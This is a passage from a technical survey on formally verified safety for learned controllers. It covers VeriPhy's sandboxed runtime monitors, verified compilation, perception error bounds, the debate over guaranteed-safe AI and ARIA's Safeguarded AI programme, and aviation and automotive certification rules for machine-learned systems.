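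Simulations with random errors, 10,000 runs from each grid point, missed many unsafe states, probably because a crash requires a series of errors in a harmful direction and random errors tend to cancel out.

The result holds only if e stays within its limits throughout the run. It also depends on the solver, which approximates V between grid points and does not produce a certificate that a separate program could check.

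### VeriPhy: from a proof to machine code

A proof about equations and a monitor derived from it still have to become a program. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, ModelPlex monitors cannot run directly on a real machine without error, because they calculate with exact real numbers. VeriPhy turns a verified dL model into an executable in four steps:

1. KeYmaera X checks the safety proof of the model.
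2. VeriPhy builds a sandbox around the untrusted controller. This program combines the action test and fallback from the previous section with a model monitor that runs after each period. KeYmaera X proves the sandbox safe.
3. VeriPhy replaces every real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers and rounds the ends outwards. A comparison can then come out true, false or unknown. If the car's distance lies between 42.80 and 42.83 m and the threshold between 42.81 and 42.82 m, the answer is unknown, and the sandbox brakes.
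4. VeriPhy writes the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, which produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

The final theorem connects the machine code to the original safety property. The machine is in a safe state as long as the program reports no departure from the model and the theorem's other assumptions hold. Bohrer and colleagues proved this with three theorem provers, because no single one could handle differential equations, machine arithmetic and compilation together.

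| Possible source of error | What VeriPhy does | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The proof in KeYmaera X | A verified checker goes through it again, which took 6.5 seconds for the robot example | The solver for real arithmetic, the program that reads the proof, and a translation by hand between two provers |
| Rounding and overflow | Proved interval arithmetic | Sensor readings, which the theorem treats as exact |
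| Compilation | The CakeML compiler comes with its own proof | The cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code |
| The untrusted controller | The sandbox tests each action | The barrier that stops the controller from overwriting the sandbox's memory |
| Sensors and motors | About 150 lines of logic state how their drivers should behave | The drivers themselves |
| The physics | The model monitor detects departures | The fallback, which has no guarantee after a departure |

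The theorem's other assumption is that each control cycle finishes within a stated limit, and the monitor can detect a late cycle only afterwards. The program can also stop if it runs out of memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and ran with two controllers, one correct and one designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the sandbox switched to the fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped before reaching one that approached.

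In simulations, the monitor tolerated small disturbances and detected both large ones and an obstacle that moved to cause a collision.

The experiment also shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions, although the margins were enough for a toy robot. In the model, the robot stops instantly. The real one needs about 2.5 cm, so the researchers built that margain into the distance reading. The sensor could be off by as much as 3 cm, which is more than the final gap. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the sensor's driver, and the limit in the simulations was 220.

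### Later verified pipelines

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used VeriPhy for robots that accelerate and follow curved paths between waypoints. They proved that the robot obeys its speed limits and reaches its waypoints. In their experiments, the model's assumptions held, but following the model more closely reduced performance. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work used constructive hybrid games (discussed in an earlier section) to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of model.

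*HyPLC* (2019) applies the idea to programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factories and waterworks. It translates verified dL controllers into code these computers can run. It also translates existing controller code into dL, so that an engineer can combine it with equations for the physical process and try to prove the whole system safe.

*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent work on compilation. It translates a mathematical formula through a series of intermediate languages to LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers share. SPIRAL, an older, unverified program, decides how to rearrange the formula so that it runs fast. HELIX then proves in Rocq that each rearrangement preserves the formula's meaning, so SPIRAL is another proposer that doesn't have to be trusted.

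Zaliva and colleagues use a safety monitor for a mobile robot as their main example. HELIX uses floating-point numbers instead of VeriPhy's integer intervals, and the proof includes an analysis of the monitor's rounding error. They leave the last step, from LLVM IR to machine code, to other projects. They also start from the formula, so somebody else has to prove that it keeps the robot safe.

### Cameras and other perception

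A laser sensor returns a distance with an error that an engineer can bound, whereas a camera returns hundreds of thousands of numbers. Verifying a network that steers from images would require describing every image the camera could record from a given position, in every kind of light and weather and with every pattern of tyre marks. Nobody knows how to define this input region exactly.

One approach replaces the camera with a generator, a second network that turns a state and a few random numbers into an artificial image. The generator and the controller then form one large network that ordinary reachability tools can analyze. Cai, Fan and Bak verified image-based braking in this way, with the mixed results described in the section on reachable sets. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it excludes a wet runway at sunset if the generator never produces one.

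The other approach leaves images out of the proof and keeps only a bound on the error of the state estimate. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimates the sideways position p and the heading error θ from images taken by a camera on the wing. The controller then turns the aircraft at a rate of tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ).

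They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, for which the true state is known. They then asked how large the errors could be before the aircraft might leave the runway within 20 seconds. The aircraft was safe for error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, this controller could fail, but the analysis found other controller coefficients that kept the aircraft safe. Each analysis took at most two seconds.

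These percentages are easy to misread because the theorem requires every error in the run to lie within the limits. If the camera took ten images per second, a 20-second run would contain 200 images. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of producing an error outside the limits, about 47% of runs would contain at least one such error. The theorem does not cover those runs, although a single large error does not necessarily cause an accident.

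The evidence that the perception network is accurate enough therefore comes from statistical sampling, which the proof was meant to avoid. By the rule in the first section, it takes three billion test images without a violation to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a billion exceeds the limits. The test images must also follow the same distribution as those in service, which simulated images may not. The closed-loop proof is still useful because it shows how accurate the perception has to be and which errors are most dangerous, and it does not depend on how the network was trained.

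### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the same scheme as a general basis for AI safety, beyond machines whose equations fit on a few lines. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof people can audit. For the braking car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is d ≥ 0, and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

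Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about models but not about the physical world. He argued that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as living organisms, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about ordinary software in 1993. The wet road is a simple example of the problem, since one wrong number in a two-variable model is enough to cause a crash.

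Supporters can reply that a model does not have to be accurate as long as it includes what really happens. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes modelling languages that combine probabilities with ranges to which nobody can assign a probability. A specification might limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Monitors would check whether observations still fit the model. AI systems would write most of the models and proofs, and people would mainly audit the specifications and assumptions. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

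The two sides agree that a proof is only as reliable as its model. They disagree about whether people can find bounds that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. People can do this for brakes, where allowing for a wet road adds about ten metres to the distance the car needs. The forces on a docking spacecraft are also well understood. The bound for a camera rests on samples. Nobody seems to have published a bound for an AI system that affects the world by talking to millions of people, and success with cars and spacecraft is little evidence that such a bound exists. A monitor may not help either if the harm happens before the observations contradict the model.

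However, the critics' argument also applies to alternatives such as testing, which relies on assumptions about the world too and usually leaves more of them unstated. When a proof uses an explicit model, an engineer can at least see which assumptions to check by measurement, such as how the brakes perform.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann now directs it. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

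In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) originally planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in a physical setting such as energy, transport or healthcare. One group would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. The hope was that governments would then agree to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025. He said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

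According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will not hold its planned second call for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. Dalrymple looked at cybersecurity partly because feedback is faster in information technology and because AI-assisted attacks threaten power grids and air traffic control. The change also avoids much of the modelling problem, since software's behaviour follows from its code far more directly than a car's behaviour follows from the equations used to model it.

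The physical-system projects that had already started can run to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. The University of Oxford's *Sageflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility* describes one that uses learning agents to coordinate devices on the power grid, where operators will not adopt such agents without safety guarantees. Another, SAILS, applies the approach to pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. No certified controller from these projects appears to be running on physical equipment yet.

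Some of the theoretical work also continues. Projects listed as active on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include one on supermartingale certificates, one led by Abate on certifying AI agents, and one co-led by Komendantskaya, who also works on Vehicle. Ammann still names aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical devices as later applications, and describes a certified combination of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. It is undecided whether the programme will hold another call for applications in 2027, its final year.

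## What certification authorities accept as evidence

Anyone who wants to put a learned controller into an airliner or a car has to convince an authority that it is safe. Authorities have rules about which evidence they accept, but they wrote most of those rules for software that engineers design by hand.

### From hazards to assurance levels

In aviation, approval starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. The rating determines a design assurance level (DAL), and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011:

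| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, changing the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage target |

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any of its software levels. Nobody can run software for three billion hours before it flies, so certification authorities accept a disciplined development process as evidence instead.

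Much of that discipline is traceability. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, then for its software, and finally into low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code directly. The developer must show which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests cover each requirement. If the tests for all the requirements leave some code unexecuted, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

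### The credit for a proof

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proof in place of many reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. Because a proof does not execute code, it cannot produce coverage figures, so the developer must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts. Some tests must still be run on the real computer. Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's most critical software before DO-333 appeared.

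If aviation rules applied to the braking car, DO-333 would cover only part of its proof. The monitor's formula, which accepts an acceleration only if the obstacle is far enough away, would be a software requirement. DO-333 covers proofs like VeriPhy's, which show that the machine code implements this formula. The dL proof that the formula keeps the car away from the obstacle concerns the physical system, so it belongs to an earlier step, in which engineers validate the requirements under ARP4754B. That standard accepts analysis as one of several methods.

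The rules on tool qualification in DO-330, a companion standard, cover the programs that produce and check proofs. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and its output is not verified. A language model that writes a proof for KeYmaera X should therefore not need qualification, because KeYmaera X checks the proof, but KeYmaera X itself would. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) took a similar view in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

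A checker usually falls into the lowest of five tool qualification levels, because it can fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one. At that level, its user mainly has to define what the tool should do and test that it does it. For A and B software, the required level rises by one if the developer also relies on the checker's result to skip other activities. A verifier with a rare bug, like the one researchers found in auto_LiRPA, could pass such tests. A checker with its own correctness proof, such as the one in Imandra, gives stronger evidence than qualification requires.

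### Why a trained network fits poorly

Traceability fails at the last step for a trained network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that the designer cannot derive low-level requirements for a network, because the trained weights take their place. For example, the certified docking policy with two layers of 20 ReLUs has over 500 weights, and none corresponds to the speed limit or any other requirement.

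Coverage also stops being a meaningful measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), written by employees of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

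An explicit controller avoids both problems, even if an AI system proposed it. Engineers could write the eight gains of the docking controller by Jain and colleagues into the low-level requirements and trace the code to those requirements. DO-178C has no objective about how the engineers found the gains, although they would have to justify them. The FAA likewise holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It also planned a policy asking applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or documents. No one seems to have tested this route in a published approval yet.

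### Learning assurance or a proof

EASA's answer for networks is learning assurance, which means finding and correcting errors in the learning process so that the trained component meets its requirements and works on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives require a developer to:

- show that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the intended conditions
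- test the model on data kept separate from the training data
- give quantified bounds on how well its performance carries over to new inputs
- record the whole process, so that an auditor can trace how each version of the model came about
- show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it

A proof about the finished network, such as one from VerSAILLE, needs none of this except the last item.

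No official document appears to let proofs about a trained model replace evidence about how it was trained, or the reverse. EASA's conference paper states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". But EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help meet some learning assurance objectives by assessing a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. A proof can therefore count as evidence within learning assurance, but it does not exempt a developer from the objectives about data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA has not specified which tools are good enough.

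Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment. Developers have to qualify the training tools only if they claim that training reliably produces a safe model.

The FAA puts more weight on the deployed model, and worries that the planned industry standard for machine learning concentrates on the development process instead. But it also expects statistical evidence, including evidence on the model's expected error and on whether the data cover every valid input. Its roadmap treats formal methods as a research subject rather than an accepted method.

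There is also a technical reason to require both. The FAA's regulations require equipment to perform its intended function as well as avoid unacceptable hazards, and a safety proof covers only the hazards. The vancomycin device that never gives a measurable dose could be proved safe but would fail as a medical device. Evidence about the data adds little support for the proved property, because the proof already covers the inputs that the data missed. An applicant could make this argument to an authority, but no published rule guarantees that the authority would accept it.

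The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general scheme called the Overarching Properties, which could accommodate both kinds of evidence. An applicant argues for three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything the product does beyond its specification is harmless.

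The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A closed-loop safety proof directly addresses innocuity for the states it covers, but does not help establish intent.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the scheme on a hypothetical level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from three cameras, and an autopilot then steers it to the runway's centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, but the report does not represent FAA policy, and the researchers think the method needs more work.

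### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general requirements for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

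For now, EASA handles applications case by case, using its concept papers as guidance. In June 2026, it released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not accept machine learning in level A or B components at first.

The planned industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, gave a publication target of June 2026. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

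The first issue of the standard will cover software only up to level C and will exclude models that keep learning in service. It will also cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. That limit excludes most of the controllers in the preceding sections, because their developers used reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report, targeted for June 2027, on how reinforcement learning differs from what the standard covers. The collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues checked were trained by supervised learning, but collision-avoidance software normally has to meet the stricter level B.

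The FAA's roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements. It scheduled draft policies for late 2024 and papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for formal guidance. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

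For run-time guards, a standard already exists. ASTM F3269, which its publisher revised in 2021, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with monitors and a fallback. But the FAA's roadmap still lists run-time assurance as a research topic and raises three questions about it:

1. Did the designers build the monitor's model correctly?
2. If the fallback can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main controller?
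3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The second question is easy to answer in the braking-car example, where the fallback is safe but never reaches the destination. The other two questions are about the plant model and the proof. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from another FAA-sponsored project, assessed run-time assurance and still recommended new standards specifically for AI.

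For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends two standards to AI: ISO 26262, on faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a fault. It covers data and training as well as the safety argument for the finished system. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation and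 vehicle rules.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

For its first application to the FAA, Collins Aerospace chose software that suggests the best cruising altitude and leaves the decision to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is level D because a bad suggestion has only minor consequences.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins submitted:

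- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- the training data, how Collins collected them, and the training procedure
- test results showing that the network meets its requirements

The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the regulations. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document that settles a new question for one project. The network had to meet the same level of assurance as ordinary software would. The agreement covers this function on several kinds of equipment, but it is not a general approval of neural networks.

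This case was well suited to testing because the original algorithm could supply the right answer for any input. Collins could therefore check the learned system against it as often as it liked. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference. The published summary of the evidence does not include a formal proof.

### A car that drives under supervision

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that the approval involved more than 400 requirements. Part of the approval relied on an exception in EU law for technology that common rules do not yet cover.

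In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the approval authority RDW says Tesla supplied data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and reviewed the statistics. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs, over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. The document does not mention a proof or an inspection of the network's training.

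The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands. RDW said that extending it to the whole EU would require a vote by the member states. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By its account, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents since the approval.

By the rule from the first section, 24 million kilometres without such an incident support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one per eight million kilometres. This is useful evidence about common failures. But there are only a few deaths per billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so a comparison of fatal crashes would need hundreds of millions of kilometres. The figure also describes the system and an attentive driver together, so it does not show how the network would perform alone.

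### A safety case for the braking car

A safety case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes one for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes. Its developers combined the argument with run-time monitors, simulations that tested their models, and verification of the networks that interpret sonar images.

No published approval seems to combine all the methods in the preceding sections, but the braking car example shows what such a case could look like. The car's policy is an unverified network behind a run-time guard, and the proof assumes braking of only 4 m/s² to allow for wet roads.

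| Claim | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The main hazard is hitting an obstacle ahead, and d ≥ 0 expresses its absence | Hazard analysis | Judgement |
| In the model, every action that the envelope permits is safe | dL proof | Proof |
| The checkers have not accepted a false proof | Tool qualification and a second, independent checker | Tests and judgement |
| The guard's machine code enforces the envelope | Chain of proofs from model to code | Proof |
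| The guard runs on time, and the policy cannot overwrite its memory | Timing tests and analysis of the computer | Tests and judgement |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² within the assumed delay | Braking tests with wet roads, worn tyres and heavy loads | Tests, and judgement that they cover real conditions |
| The sensors detect every obstacle, with errors inside the assumed limits | Sensor trials | Tests, and judgement that they cover real conditions |

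None of these claims is about whether the policy is good. The developer would still need road trials to show that the car drives properly, but the argument about collisions would not depend on those trials.

The proofs also make the remaining tests more manageable. Suppose the target is one collision per billion hours, and the car needs full braking once every 10,000 hours. Even if every stop with braking below 4 m/s² causes a collision, the car can meet the target as long as such weak stops make up no more than one in 100,000 hard stops. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test stops without a weak one, which is expensive but far more practical than three billion hours of driving.

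However, this calculation depends on how the policy behaves. A bad policy might need the fallback on every trip, and the brakes could fall short at each intervention. The number of interventions would not matter if the brakes always delivered 4 m/s², but nobody can be certain that they will. The developer therefore needs to limit how often the guard intervenes, for example by disabling the policy after too many interventions. The calculation also treats hard stops and weak brakes as unrelated, although rain makes both more likely. Whether the tests allow for this properly is also a matter of judgement.

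An authority would also have to decide which assurance level the policy needs. If the guard alone prevents collisions, a developer could argue that the guard should meet the highest level and the policy a much lower one. Conventional aircraft design allows this argument when the two parts are sufficiently independent. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published a rule on whether a proved guard would justify a lower level for the policy.
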